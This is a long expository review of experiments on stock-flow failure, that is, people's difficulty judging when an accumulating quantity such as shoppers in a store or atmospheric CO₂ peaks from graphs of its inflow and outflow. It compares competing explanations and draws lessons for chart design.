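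More tellingly, 56 percent of students ticked "can't be determined" for the parallel lines, compared with about 11 percent of the students in the bank account experiment who saw Sterman's original graph. Cronin and Gonzalez suggest that students were looking for the highest point or the widest gap. A constant gap has no widest point, and both lines peak in the same minute. Students who relied on the peaks would have had to say the store was fullest and emptiest at the same time, which they knew was impossible, so they gave up.

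The next experiment, by Cronin and colleagues, used the 12-minute data in the table near the start of this section. They randomly assigned 271 students in the following year's MIT course to see the data as a line graph, a bar graph, a table of numbers or a paragraph of text. They expected bars to be clearer than lines because shoppers are separate people, while a line suggests a continuous flow, like water. The scores cover the 264 students who gave usable answers.

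| Format | Students | Right about "fullest" | Right about "emptiest" | Share of wrong "fullest" answers at the peak of the net flow | Share of wrong "fullest" answers that were "can't be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% | 44% | 48% |
| Bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% | 16% | 68% |
| Table | 78 | 54% | 45% | 3% | 58% |
| Text | 59 | 47% | 42% | 6% | 48% |

Students given a table or a text did no better on the questions about the level than students given a graph, and they made more mistakes about the flows. Students did somewhat better with the bar graph than with the line graph, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07 for when the store was fullest and 0.16 for when it was emptiest). Later researchers studied the design of the graph and the wording of the questions more closely.

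To judge whether fewer data points help, Cronin and colleagues compared the line-graph group with the 173 students who had done the 30-minute task. In the line-graph group, 52 percent correctly identified when the store was fullest and 41 percent when it was emptiest, against 44 and 31 percent on the 30-minute task. Neither difference was significant, but the line-graph group had only 63 of the 264 students who did the shorter task. All four groups together scored 56 and 46 percent, and differences of 12 and 15 points between groups this large would seldom arise by chance. The shorter task may therefore have been slightly easier, although Cronin and colleagues warn that the two sets of students took the task in different years and could have differed themselves. Even on the shorter task, more than four in ten MIT graduate students couldn't tell when the store was fullest.

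### Writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5

Perhaps people know how a stock builds up but don't think of it when they see the graph. Cronin and colleagues tested this idea by giving 37 George Mason students a warm-up exercise. A store starts empty, and every minute for five minutes, ten people enter and five leave. The students had to write down how many people were in the store at the end of each minute. The right answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

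Eighteen of the 37 got it wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. They had again calculated the net flow correctly, as 10 minus 5, but had again left out the people already in the store.

All the students then answered the four usual questions about another five-minute graph.

| Students | Number | Right about "fullest" | Right about "emptiest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, from another semester | 37 | 8% | 16% |
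| Warm-up | 37 | 27% | 38% |
| Those who got the warm-up right | 19 | 53% | 68% |
| Those who got the warm-up wrong | 18 | 0% | 6% |

The warm-up seems to have helped a little. The gains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 on both questions), and the paper notes that the comparison group came from a different semester. Its conclusion that the exercise had little impact is rather harsh, given that the number of students in the group who found the peak went from 3 to 10.

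The warm-up also shows two kinds of failure. About half of the students couldn't add up a constant net flow even when the instructions told them to give the number of people in the store at each minute. Cronin and colleagues conclude that these students lacked the knowledge rather than merely failing to use it. The other half could do the addition, but nearly half of them still couldn't say a few minutes later when a store was fullest. Their difficulty was recognising that the new question called for the same addition.

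### Drawing the number of people in the store

When people answer with a single minute, we can't tell whether they expect the level's whole curve to look like the flow's. Cronin and colleagues therefore gave 282 students in a later MIT class a graph of people entering and leaving, and asked them to draw below it how the number of people in the store changed. Each student got one of eight simple patterns, without numbers on the vertical axis. A drawing counted as correct if it rose, fell and changed steepness at the right times, so students could do the task without calculating.

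Overall, 54 percent drew the right shape. The results for each pattern were as follows.

| Pattern of the flows | Correct drawing | Wrong drawings | Share of wrong drawings counted as copies of a flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flows constant, more people leaving | Straight line down | 17% | 33% |
| Both flows fall, gap constant | Straight line | 22% | 56% |
| Inflow rises to meet a higher, constant outflow | Falls more and more slowly | 42% | 69% |
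| Inflow rises away from a constant outflow | Rises faster and faster | 56% | 89% |
| Inflow falls to meet a lower, constant outflow | Rises more and more slowly | 44% | 80% |
| Inflow rises to meet the outflow halfway, then drops again | Falls, levels off, falls again | 69% | 56% |
| Inflow rises above the outflow, then returns to it | Rises in an S-shape | 47% | 57% |
| Inflow rises above the outflow in an S-shape | Rises faster and faster, then in a straight line | 81% | 89% |

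Cronin and colleagues report that 71 percent of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow. They attribute these drawings to the correlation heuristic, which would also lead a student to think the store is fullest when the net flow is highest.

The 71 percent needs a small correction. The paper's percentages work out at 92 copies among 130 wrong drawings, but seven of the 92 came from students who saw the inflow fall towards the outflow and drew a straight line going up. These students had worked out that the store was still filling, and the researchers counted their drawings as copies of the net flow turned upside down. If those seven are not counted as copies, 65 percent of the wrong drawings copied a flow. Either way, about a third of all 282 students copied one.

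Some of the patterns are better evidence of copying than others. When the inflow rises in a straight line above a constant outflow, the level should curve upwards, but most students who got this wrong drew a rising straight line. A student who knew only that the store was filling, and didn't think about how fast, would have drawn the same thing. The S-shaped inflow is a clearer test because it levels off at the end, when the store is filling fastest. With this inflow, 89 percent of the wrong drawings followed the S, so they showed the number of people levelling off just when it was rising fastest. The inflow that rises towards a higher outflow is a clearer test still. In that pattern, 44 percent of the wrong drawings rose with the inflow, although more people were leaving than entering at every moment before the end.

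This last result shows that some people do copy the inflow. The common summary that people confuse the inflow with the level is therefore partly true of drawings, but much less true of answers about when the store is fullest. Students also found the level harder to draw when it fell. When the inflow only met the outflow halfway, 31 percent drew the level correctly, compared with 53 percent when the inflow rose above the outflow and returned. The paper mistakenly reports better performance on the falling level.

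Everyday experience may not teach people to abandon the heuristic, because the heuristic sometimes gives the right answer. If the net flow grows exponentially as e^(gt), and the stock starts at 1/g, the stock grows as e^(gt)/g, which has the same shape. The US federal deficit and the national debt both rose strongly between 1950 and 2005, with a correlation of 0.80. Someone who expected the debt to move with the deficit would have seemed right except when the deficit shrank.

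### Three explanations of the mistake

Researchers agree on what people get wrong but disagree about why. Booth Sweeney and Sterman, and later Cronin and colleagues, think people match patterns, as in the drawings above. They suggest that school may encourage this, since children spend a lot of time on problems where one quantity grows in proportion to another. They have no data on this and present it as a question for further research.

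Cronin and Gonzalez think that pattern matching is too general an explanation. In their view people do calculate, but with the wrong equation. They use

stock = inflow − outflow

which leaves out the stock that was already there.

To test this, they gave Sterman's graph to 36 undergraduates in a management course at a public university. Thirty of them were wrong about when the store was fullest, and 25 of those 30 chose the moment with the largest net inflow. Thirty-one were wrong about when it was emptiest, and 16 of them chose the moment with the largest net outflow. If the students had simply been drawn to conspicuous points, their answers would have been spread more widely across the peaks and gaps.

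A second graph in the same experiment had one moment when the gap between the flows was widest and several when it was narrowest. Cronin and Gonzalez expected students to pick the moment with the widest gap as the time when the store was fullest, and to tick "can't be determined" for when it was emptiest, because several minutes would seem equally good. About half instead ticked "can't be determined" for both questions. Cronin and Gonzalez suggest that people may answer the two questions as a pair, or may find outflows harder to take into account than inflows.

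It is hard to tell a wrong equation from pattern matching, because someone who believes that the level equals inflow minus outflow will draw a level that looks like the net flow. The experiment with four formats offers some evidence, because a student using the wrong equation could apply it to the table of numbers by subtracting in each row and choosing minute 2, where the difference is 5. Only 3 percent of the wrong answers from the table were minute 2, compared with 44 percent from the line graph, so most people don't seem to look for the largest difference unless they can see it. However, the students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 were using this equation. It describes what many people do when they have to calculate, but is less convincing as an explanation of what they do with a graph.

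The third explanation is that people form a misleading picture of the problem at the start and can't correct it. Cronin and Gonzalez conclude that the graph is the main cause, because it draws attention to the flows and doesn't show the level. Fischer and Gonzalez, in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, propose that people look at local details of the graph when they should look at it as a whole. Cronin and colleagues liken the task to an insight problem, which is baffling until a person sees it the right way and easy after that. Their students were confident in their wrong answers, which fits this comparison.

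Results from the four formats suggest that the graph affects which mistake people make much more than whether they make one. When a table or text replaced the line graph, almost no students chose the moment of largest net inflow, but the number of right answers barely changed, and more of the students who were wrong ticked "can't be determined".

### Listening to people solve the task

Written answers reveal little about how people reached them, so several researchers have asked people to think aloud while working. The largest such study, *Thinking Aloud While Solving a Stock‐Flow Task* (Korzilius, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2014), was done in Nijmegen. Participants talked about the biggest difference between inflow and outflow at a particular moment, as one would expect from the correlation heuristic, but they also used other kinds of reasoning that led to wrong answers.

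Raaijmakers and colleagues studied 115 second-year business students, of whom 50 thought aloud and 65 wrote their answers. Six recordings were unusable. In the other 44, the researchers looked for students who judged the level from a single flow, or from the difference between the flows, at one moment. Twenty-seven reasoned this way on both questions about the level, 5 on one, and 12 on neither. Two researchers classified the recordings independently and agreed on 83 percent. The category includes students who looked at only one flow, so the 27 can't all count as using the net-flow form of the correlation heuristic.

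Thinking aloud didn't change how well people did, so the recordings are probably a fair sample of how students approach the task in silence. Students who reasoned from a single moment got fewer answers right. Students who said they enjoy thinking hard were less likely to reason that way. The 31 students whose times the researchers could use spent a little over five minutes on average, and how long they took made no difference. This fits the experiments in which extra motivation failed to help.

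Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021) studied metacognition, or how people monitor and steer their own thinking, in *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*. They recorded 40 trainee mathematics teachers at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, one at a time, doing the department store task and then the square-wave bathtub task. A researcher told them only whether an answer was correct, and anyone who was wrong could try again.

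Six of the 40 students answered all four questions about the store correctly on their first attempt, and eight more did on their second. The other 26 never did. The bathtub task was easier, with 20 students solving it on their first attempt and 7 more on their second.

The researchers sorted the students' plans for the store into three levels. Eight students looked at only one flow or had no coherent plan. One of them placed the peak at minute 4 because the most people entered then. Twenty-one compared the two flows and looked for the moment when the difference was greatest. The other 11 thought about how people build up in the store over the half hour, and nine of them solved the task. Subtracting the flows but forgetting the people already in the store was therefore more than twice as common as ignoring one of the flows.

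Some students changed their approach as they worked. Eight of those who solved the task first looked at the difference between the flows, then noticed the point where the lines cross. One student paused partway to say, "I am just focusing on the extremes", before deciding to add up the differences. Another objected that the graph showed how many people entered and left, but not how many were in the store. That may be why so many people tick "can't be determined". They are right that the number is unknown, but the task requires only the time.

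On the store task, 36 of the 40 students did not try to check their answers. When told they were wrong, most of those who never solved it went over their calculations or repeated the same method without rereading the question. A few knew something was wrong, including one who said, "I know the answer is not correct, but this is my answer."

Poor planning and checking could be a cause of the failure, as Aşık and Doğança Küçük suggest, or a consequence of it, since a student who doesn't know that the level depends on everything that came in and went out has nothing to check an answer against. The study can't separate the two. The researchers also scored the recordings together, so there is no independent test of their judgments. Their paper is inconsistent about the nine students who explicitly mentioned that people were accumulating in the store. According to the results, five of them failed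 because adding up minute by minute took too long, but according to the discussion, five succeeded.

Another think-aloud study suggests that the same person may do well or badly depending on the kind of question. Röder, in *The Attempt to Boost Stock Flow Performance*, tested 20 people in Chemnitz, mostly psychology students. They averaged 69.5 percent on four tasks in which they drew the water level in a bathtub. They then saw a graph of guests checking in and out of a hotel, and only 35 percent could say when it was fullest and emptiest. The lines on the hotel graph were more ragged, and only the drawings could earn partial credit, so the gap between the two scores exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Seven of the ten men and none of the ten women answered the hotel questions correctly, but with so few participants the size of that difference is very uncertain.

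In *Seeing with the mind*, Veldhuis and Korzilius gave 88 highly educated young adults several online tasks, including the department store task. They found that people who used the correlation heuristic in one task, copying the pattern of the flow, often didn't use it in another. People who were better at imagining how a folded and punched sheet of paper would look when unfolded made this mistake less often. If the heuristic were a fixed belief about how quantities behave, the same people should have applied it every time.

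## Showing the flows and wording the question

If the same person copies the flow in one task and not in the next, the task may cause part of the failure. Anyone who presents an accumulating quantity has to choose which curves to draw, which numbers to print and what to ask about them. Researchers have varied all three, and some changes more than doubled the share of right answers while others had no effect.

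Cronin and colleagues called stock-flow failure "a robust phenomenon", partly because presenting the flows as bars, tables or text had helped so little. Their critics reply that participants were asked the same four questions in every format.

### Rewriting the questions in Helsinki

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen (2013), in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, argue that the department store task obscures accumulation even for people who understand it, by which they mean people who know that a level rises when inflow exceeds outflow and falls when outflow exceeds inflow. None of the four questions tests this. The graph also gives no starting number, so people who try to add up the net flow from the start get stuck at once. The quick solution depends on noticing that the lines cross only once, which the researchers regard as a test of insight.

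They blame four features of the original form. People can read the answers to the two flow questions straight off the graph, so they expect to read the other answers off it too. The peaks and the widest gap draw attention. The "can't be determined" box can make people suspect that some questions have no answer. The question about the emptiest moment requires comparing two areas, and its difficulty may shake people's confidence in their other answers.

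To test this, they gave original and rewritten forms to volunteers in classes at Helsinki University of Technology. In the first three experiments, the new form left out the questions about the flows and the "can't be determined" box. It first asked when the number of people in the store increased and decreased, and then when the store was fullest and emptiest. In the fourth experiment, the researchers made smaller changes to the original form. Some volunteers had to explain to the store's manager, in a couple of sentences, how to use the graph.

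| Experiment | Change to the form | People (new form, original form) | Right about "fullest" (new, original) | Right about "emptiest" (new, original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New questions, smoother lines | 32, 37 | 88%, 41% | 72%, 24% |
| 2 | New questions, original lines | 63, none | 90%, none | 76%, none |
| 3 | As in 2, but with separate questions for "increase" and "decrease" | 113, 106 | 58%, 57% | Conflicting figures |
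| 4 | Written explanation, no question about "emptiest" | 51, 48 | 55%, 44% | Not asked |
| 4 | No question about "emptiest" | 52, 48 | 69%, 44% | Not asked |
| 4 | Written explanation | 50, 48 | 70%, 44% | 50%, 31% |

In the first experiment, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 trials. The people with the new form happened to be 93 percent men, compared with 65 percent of the others, but the researchers found essentially the same results when they analysed men and women separately.

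The third experiment was three times as large and found no effect, even though its form was almost the same as the one in the second experiment, where 90 percent found the peak. Splitting the opening question in two may have removed the effect, or the second class may have been better at such problems. Nobody in that class got the original form, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

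Two tables give different results for how many people correctly identified the emptiest moment in the third experiment. One lists 57 percent for the new form and 48 percent for the original, while the other lists 48 percent for the new form. The original form's average across all the experiments is 34 percent, which is possible only if it scored about 39 percent in this one, so the correct figures are probably 48 percent for the new form and 39 percent for the original. Either way, the gap is nine points and could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

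In the fourth experiment, asking for an explanation raised the score by 26 points when the form included the question about the emptiest moment, and lowered it by 14 when it didn't. Averaged across the groups, asking for an explanation and dropping the question each raised the score by about five points. With about 50 people in each group, neither average effect differs reliably from zero. The order of the questions made no difference, as Cronin and colleagues had also found.

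Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that the poor results come from how researchers frame the problem, not from a new cognitive bias. When they write that the scores doubled, they compare their first two experiments with the MIT students' 44 and 31 percent, and they don't explain the third. Their evidence does show that most people can say when a store fills and empties if asked directly, since between 75 and 89 percent did so. But in the third experiment, 75 percent correctly said when the number of people increased and only 58 percent correctly said when it was highest, so at least one person in six knew when the store was filling and still missed its peak.

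### Moving and stretching the lines

Hämäläinen and colleagues also suspected that the jagged lines made the task harder, but people did equally well with smooth and jagged lines in their first two experiments. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, studied the shape of the graph with far more people. They drew 18 versions of the department store graph. The lines crossed at minute 10, 15 or 20. The larger area between them lay either before or after the crossing and was two, three or four times the size of the smaller one. In every version, the store filled until the lines crossed and then emptied.

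The researchers recruited the 957 participants online and paid them 50 cents each. Participants first judged which area was larger in each of the 18 graphs, and they were right about 98 percent of the time. Each then answered the four standard questions about one graph. Only 18 percent found when the store was fullest and 13 percent when it was emptiest, and none of the three features made a significant difference. People who were better at comparing the areas did no better on the questions about the level.

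The researchers hoped that judging areas would lead people to see the graph as a whole. Because everyone judged the areas first, the experiment can't show whether this helped a little. It does rule out the explanation that people get the emptiest moment wrong because they can't see which area is larger. They can see it, but they don't know that the areas matter.

Gonzalez and colleagues also write that people used the correlation heuristic less than in earlier studies, where it accounted for 59 percent of errors about the fullest moment. But they divided the count of each type of error by the total errors on all four questions, which makes every share look small. Of the 782 wrong answers about the fullest moment, 403, or 52 percent, were the moment when the inflow or net flow peaked.

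### Putting the problem into words

For *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen (2012) tested 277 students and members of the public at Heidelberg. They suspected that graphs and tables full of numbers lead people to calculate when they should compare the flows.

In one set of tasks, people saw a graph of a level and had to draw an inflow and an outflow that would produce it. In the usual version, where the graph shows the start of the inflow as a line but the outflow only as a single dot, 16 percent drew a correct answer. The share was 30 percent when the outflow was also a line, 29 percent when the instructions gave the starting level, and 40 percent with both changes. However, each version had its own story, such as one about club members or a squirrel's nuts, so part of the gain may come from the story.

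Another 30 people read the 12-minute department store data as text. Half of them also learned that 32 people were in the store at the beginning. Twelve of these 15 solved the task, compared with 6 of the 15 who didn't get the number. Since the task doesn't require the number, Fischer and Degen take the result as a sign that people try to calculate and can't begin without it, which supports part of the Helsinki argument. But the groups were very small, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the doubled success rate.

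A further 107 people answered multiple-choice questions that contained no graph and few or no numbers. In one, you have been filling a leaking bathtub for ten minutes and are now happy with the water level. Should you open the tap further, leave it, or close it a little? Of those given this question, 98 percent chose to close it a little. On a question about saving money in a piggy bank, 90 percent answered correctly. The hardest question stated that CO₂ emissions are twice as high as absorptions and asked what happens to the amount in the atmosphere if emissions fall by 30 percent. The correct answer, which 70 percent chose, is that it keeps rising, because emissions are still 1.4 times absorptions.

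These results are much better than those of any department store experiment with the original form. Fischer and Degen argue that the verbal questions are equivalent to the older tasks, since each has one stock, one inflow and one outflow. But the bathtub question requires one comparison at one moment, while the department store task requires people to follow a comparison as it changes over half an hour. Guessing also helps more when there are only three options. If everyone who didn't know the answer to the CO₂ question had guessed at random, a score of 70 percent would mean that about 55 percent knew it.

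Drawn answers hid some of what the same 107 people understood. Given a graph of the flows, 83 percent chose the right statement about what happens to the level, and 89 percent chose the right relation between the flows for a level that falls or stays constant. Only 57 percent could then draw the relation they had chosen. To show that two flows were equal, 22 percent drew two parallel lines some distance apart. A researcher who saw only the drawings would conclude that these people thought the level stays constant whenever the two flows change by the same amount.

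Fischer and Degen also expected people to copy the shape of the level less often if the graph showed the inflow falling while the level rose. This made no difference, since 16 percent of people solved that version and 17 percent solved the one in which both rose. On this point their evidence favours Cronin and colleagues, because the format didn't cause the copying.

### Seeing the whole pattern

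Fischer and Gonzalez explain these results by where people direct their attention. A large triangle made of small squares can be seen as a triangle or as a collection of squares, and they think a graph of flows is similar. Someone who looks at single minutes (local processing) sees peaks and gaps. Someone who looks at the whole graph (global processing) sees a period when more people enter than leave, followed by one when more leave than enter.

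They tested this on 148 Americans recruited online. Everyone answered the standard questions, without the "can't be determined" box, and new questions about the same graph. The new questions asked how the number of people entering compared with the number leaving between minutes 1 and 14, and again between minutes 14 and 30. They then asked whether the number of people in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable in each period.

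*Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (Fischer, 2015) gives separate results for the 43 participants who first did a neutral exercise rather than one meant to change how they looked at things. On the standard questions, 19 percent of this group correctly identified when the store was fullest and 16 percent when it was emptiest. On the new questions, 65 percent correctly said that the store was filling in the first period and 84 percent that it was emptying in the second. In the whole sample, people who were more confident in their answers to the new questions were more often right, while confidence and accuracy were unrelated on the standard questions.

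The new questions are easier, however, because they tell people where to divide the half hour and offer only three answers. Fischer and Gonzalez reply that if the wording just revealed more of the answer, people should also have done better on the questions about the flows. But about nine in ten already answered those correctly with the old wording, which left little room to improve.

Two details in the same data are harder to explain by format. Of the 43 people, 91 percent said that more people entered than left during the first period, but only 65 percent said the store was filling. So at least about a quarter compared the flows correctly and still got the direction of the level wrong, though they had no calculation to do and no peak to find. Also, those who answered the new questions first did no better on the standard ones afterwards (19 percent right against 18), even though they had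 just worked on a question that divided the half hour at the correct answer.

The evidence on attention itself is thin. In a comparison of only 43 people, those who tended to match figures by their overall shape got 24 percent of the standard questions about the level right, against 8 percent for those who matched them by their small parts. In one exercise, participants looked at maps of American states and described either the state's outline or the location of its capital. This had no effect on the standard questions over the whole sample. Among the 71 people who answered those questions immediately after the maps, the outline group got 27 percent right and the capital group 12 percent, but neither group differed reliably from the neutral group.

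*How important is abstraction for understanding accumulation in environmental problem solving?* reports two later studies with 353 students that partly support the idea. A format that draws attention to the whole improved answers if the researchers used it throughout the task. This fits the earlier finding that the benefit of one helpful set of questions doesn't carry over to the next.

Pictures may help as well. *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?* reports that people did better with teaching pictures that show each flow as the amount that arrives or leaves per unit of time. According to *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, replacing line graphs with pictograms had until then been the only change in how flows are shown to produce a rather strong gain. But when researchers showed births and deaths as babies and coffins, or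 as plus and minus signs, people solved the task about as often as with lines.

### Do people lack the concept?

These findings could mean either that people lack the concept of accumulation or that they have it but the usual graph and questions don't prompt them to use it.

The second reading easily explains why 98 percent of people know what to do with a leaking bathtub, and why rewritten questions sometimes raise scores so much. The first can explain these results only if it treats the easy questions as tests of something else. Stocker and Funke's *How we conceptualize climate change* gives the second reading a theoretical basis in force dynamics, a theory of how people picture forces that push and resist each other. The theory is meant to explain why a graph misleads people where a verbal description doesn't. The paper's recommendations about formats are predictions that still need testing.

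But the format explanation does not easily account for the people who agreed that more shoppers were entering than leaving but denied that the store was filling, or for the students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 in Cronin and colleagues' warm-up exercise. Neither group had to find a peak or compare areas.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as understanding. For Hämäläinen and colleagues, it is enough to know that a level rises when more comes in than goes out, and most people in these experiments show that they know this when asked directly. Cronin and colleagues expect people to use that knowledge unprompted when the flows change, which far fewer can do. The most likely explanation is that most people know the rule about direction, but many of them don't recognise that it applies to a graph of flows. If so, a better format can help those people, but it can't teach the rule to the minority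 who don't know it.

Outside the laboratory, managers read charts with no one there to ask the helpful question. If the wording of that question is what improves their judgment of accumulation, the designer has to put it on the chart.

### What a chart designer can use

A chart can state the comparison in a sentence, such as "More tickets are arriving than we are closing, so the queue is growing." The evidence for this comes from the 107 people in Heidelberg and the 148 Americans online, and both groups included people without much mathematical training. Neither experiment used a working dashboard, so how much the sentence would help on one is unknown. Some readers will probably still miss the point, as 35 percent of the 43 Americans did.

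A chart of flows should also give the starting level and draw both flows as full lines. In Heidelberg, the two changes together raised the share of correct drawings from 16 to 40 percent. Smoothing the lines or moving the point where they cross is probably not worth the effort.

A more direct solution is to plot the level itself. Over 90 percent of people can find the highest point of a plotted line, which is how they answer the questions about the flows. If the line shows the number of people in the store, its highest point shows when the store was fullest, so readers don't have to infer this from the flows.

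Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio (2019), in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, also argue that the same data can lead people to opposite judgments depending on whether they see the level or the flow. For the help desk with 200 open tickets, day 4 looks like the worst day so far on a chart of the queue, with 280 tickets open, but the best on a chart of the net flow, because the queue grew by only 5. Showing the net flow alone is especially risky because many people mistake its peak for the peak of the level.

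**A plot of the level shows readers the current level, but they still have to infer future levels.** On the evening of day 4, the line for the queue has almost flattened out at 280. The line can't show how many tickets will arrive the next day, so a reader may be wrong to expect the queue to stay near that level. If the desk closes 25 tickets, the queue will fall to 270 with 15 arrivals or rise to 315 with 60, the number that arrived on the first day.

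The line also doesn't show what a change in one flow would do. A queue that grows by 5 a day may have 30 tickets arriving and 25 closed, or 300 arriving and 295 closed. Halving the arrivals would shrink the first queue by 10 a day and the second by 145. Anyone deciding what to do next therefore needs both flows as well as the level, on the same time axis and in matching units. A forecast on the chart should include its assumption, for example "300 open tickets in four days if 30 a day keep arriving and we keep closing 25".

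## Choosing a flow that holds a level where it is wanted

In the bathtub and department store tasks, people see the flows and have to work out the level. Someone in charge of a queue, a budget or a warehouse usually has the opposite problem. They know what level they want and must find the flow that will produce it. Rearranging the accumulation equation gives the answer:

inflow = outflow + wanted change in the level per unit of time

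The required inflow is I = O + dS/dt, where O is the outflow and dS/dt is the wanted rate of change in the level. For a steady level that rate is zero, so the inflow has to equal the outflow. Raising the level by 10 units a day takes an inflow 10 units a day greater than the outflow. A person who controls the outflow instead sets it to the inflow minus the wanted rate of change.

### Slowing, stopping and reversing growth

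On the evening of day 4, the invented help desk has 280 open tickets and closes 25 a day. Suppose 30 new tickets keep arriving each day. How many tickets the desk should close each day depends on what the manager wants.

| Goal | Tickets to close each day | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Slow its growth | Between 25 and 30, for example 28 | Grows by 2 a day instead of 5 |
| Stop its growth | 30 | Stays at 280 |
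| Return it to 200 | More than 30, for example 40 for eight days, then 30 | Falls by 10 a day to 200 and stays there |

To return to 200, the desk first has to clear the 80 extra tickets. It then has to drop back to 30 a day, or the queue will go on shrinking until it is empty. **Returning a level to its old value therefore takes two flows, one after the other.**

In experiments on this kind of judgment, people often choose a flow that suits one of these goals when the task requires another.

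### Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere

The amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock. Emissions add to it, and forests and oceans remove some of it. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, put emissions at about 36 billion tons a year and removal at about 18 billion, so the stock was growing by about 18 billion tons a year. (Erik Sterner is not the John Sterman of the earlier studies.) If emissions fell by a quarter, to 27 billion tons, the stock would still grow by 9 billion tons a year. It stops growing only when emissions fall to the rate of removal.

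Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2002), in *Cloudy skies*, found that people often chose trajectories that violate conservation of matter, with carbon dioxide appearing or vanishing without a flow to account for it. Many also believed that holding emissions near their current rate would stabilise the climate.

For *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007), the same two researchers tested 212 graduate students at MIT. The students read a text based on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and saw a graph in which the amount of carbon dioxide rises more and more slowly until it levels off. A second graph showed past emissions and removal, and the students had to continue the emissions line to produce the curve in the first graph.

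The student doesn't need to calculate anything. The slope of the first curve at any date is the gap between emissions and removal. As the curve flattens, the gap must shrink, and it must be zero once the curve is level. The student can draw any emissions line that comes down to meet the removal line at that point.

According to Sterner and colleagues, 84 percent of the students violated this principle by assuming that the amount in the atmosphere would settle even if emissions exceeded removal. The wrong answers may not all have come from the same mistake. Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, say that at least half of the answers followed the correlation heuristic, giving emissions the same shape as the amount in the atmosphere.

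The real problem is harder than the drawing because forests and oceans take up less carbon dioxide when people emit less, while the help desk can close 25 tickets a day whatever happens to the queue. In the correct graph that Sterner and colleagues used, emissions fall until they meet removal, and then both lines fall together. If people cut emissions to today's rate of removal and held them there, atmospheric carbon dioxide would stop rising, then rise again as removal fell.

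### Sorting the drawings by computer

Kary and colleagues object that researchers usually judge by eye whether a drawing copies the shape of another curve, and can change their criteria after seeing the drawings. Averaging all the lines doesn't solve the problem, because if half the people draw a rising line and half a falling one, the average can be a flat line that nobody drew.

They gave a computer version of the task to 202 psychology undergraduates in Australia. The students set emissions for each of ten decades by moving a slider, and could then revise the whole line. Of these, 101 students saw the climate problem. Another 50 saw the same curves presented as a debt problem, with spending as inflow, earnings as outflow and total debt as the level. The remaining 51 solved the climate problem with the financial terms in brackets beside the climate ones.

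A statistical model then compared each student's ten values with four kinds of line: rising, falling, flat, and rising then suddenly dropping. It estimated how probable each kind was for each student, and used those probabilities to estimate how common each kind was in each version of the problem. The model therefore treated a drawing that could be either of two kinds as uncertain instead of assigning it to one.

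Rising lines were less common among students who had the debt problem, or the climate problem with the financial terms, than among those who had the climate problem alone. In the department store experiments, by contrast, a bank account made no difference. Three of the six studies that Kary and colleagues combined, with 75 of the 202 students, had already supplied the data for an earlier paper that found the same effect, so the result is only partly a new test.

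The model also has limits as a measure of understanding. A line that falls a little but stays above removal counts as a falling line, even though the amount of carbon dioxide would still be growing at the end. The model estimates how many students copied the curve, not how many would have held the level. It also still involved some judgment, as Kary and colleagues had planned three categories and made the flat line a separate one after an initial analysis of the data.

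### Asking directly how the flows must compare

Sterner and colleagues tested 214 people who had joined a free online course on sustainability at Chalmers University of Technology. The participants came from 49 countries, and most had a university degree. They saw a graph in which the amount of carbon dioxide rises to about 10 percent above its 2015 level and levels off in 2050, and chose which of four graphs of emissions and removal would produce that pattern.

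Only 21 percent chose the right graph, fewer than the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among the four. The most popular choice, taken by about 45 percent, showed emissions levelling off well above removal, which would make the stock grow steadily.

The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group answered a multiple-choice question about how emissions must compare with removal for the amount to stop increasing. Another answered the same question about the water flowing into and out of a bathtub. The third group only read an explanation that compared the atmosphere to a bathtub. Everyone then chose among the four graphs again.

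| Between the two attempts | People | Right graph at first | Right answer to the question | Right graph afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about carbon dioxide | 74 | 26% | 54% | 24% |
| Question about a bathtub | 77 | 17% | 70% | 29% |
| Explanation to read | 63 | 22% | No question | 30% |

This is better evidence than the Heidelberg verbal questions that the task hides what people know. One of the Heidelberg questions had three options, which made it easier to guess correctly, whereas here the graphs and the direct questions both had four possible answers and an "I don't know". Sterner and colleagues conclude that most people know the principle and how to use it, but not when to use it.

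The second attempt casts doubt on this conclusion. In the carbon dioxide group, 54 percent had just answered that emissions must fall to the rate of removal and stay equal to it, but only 24 percent then chose the graph that shows this. So at least 30 percent of the group gave the right rule and then picked a graph that breaks it. They had just applied the principle to the same subject, so they probably knew it was relevant. They may have had trouble seeing what "equal" looks like on a graph, as did the people in Heidelberg who drew equal flows as two parallel lines.

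The overall gain from 21 to 28 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The test treated the two attempts as if different people had made them, which makes a small improvement harder to detect, but any improvement was clearly modest.

Sterner and colleagues also asked people to explain their second choice. About a quarter matched the shapes of the curves or reasoned that a stable amount means everything is stable. Another 17 percent wrote about population growth, deforestation and other things they knew about the climate, and often answered with what they expected or hoped would happen. The financial version may have been easier for the Australian students because they had fewer opinions about an invented debt.

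A smaller group, 7.5 percent, made the opposite mistake to most people. They believed that emissions had to fall below removal before the amount could settle, because the atmosphere first had to lose everything past emissions had added. Sterner and colleagues call this "historic debt balancing". Emissions below removal would make the amount fall, but the task was only to stop it from growing.

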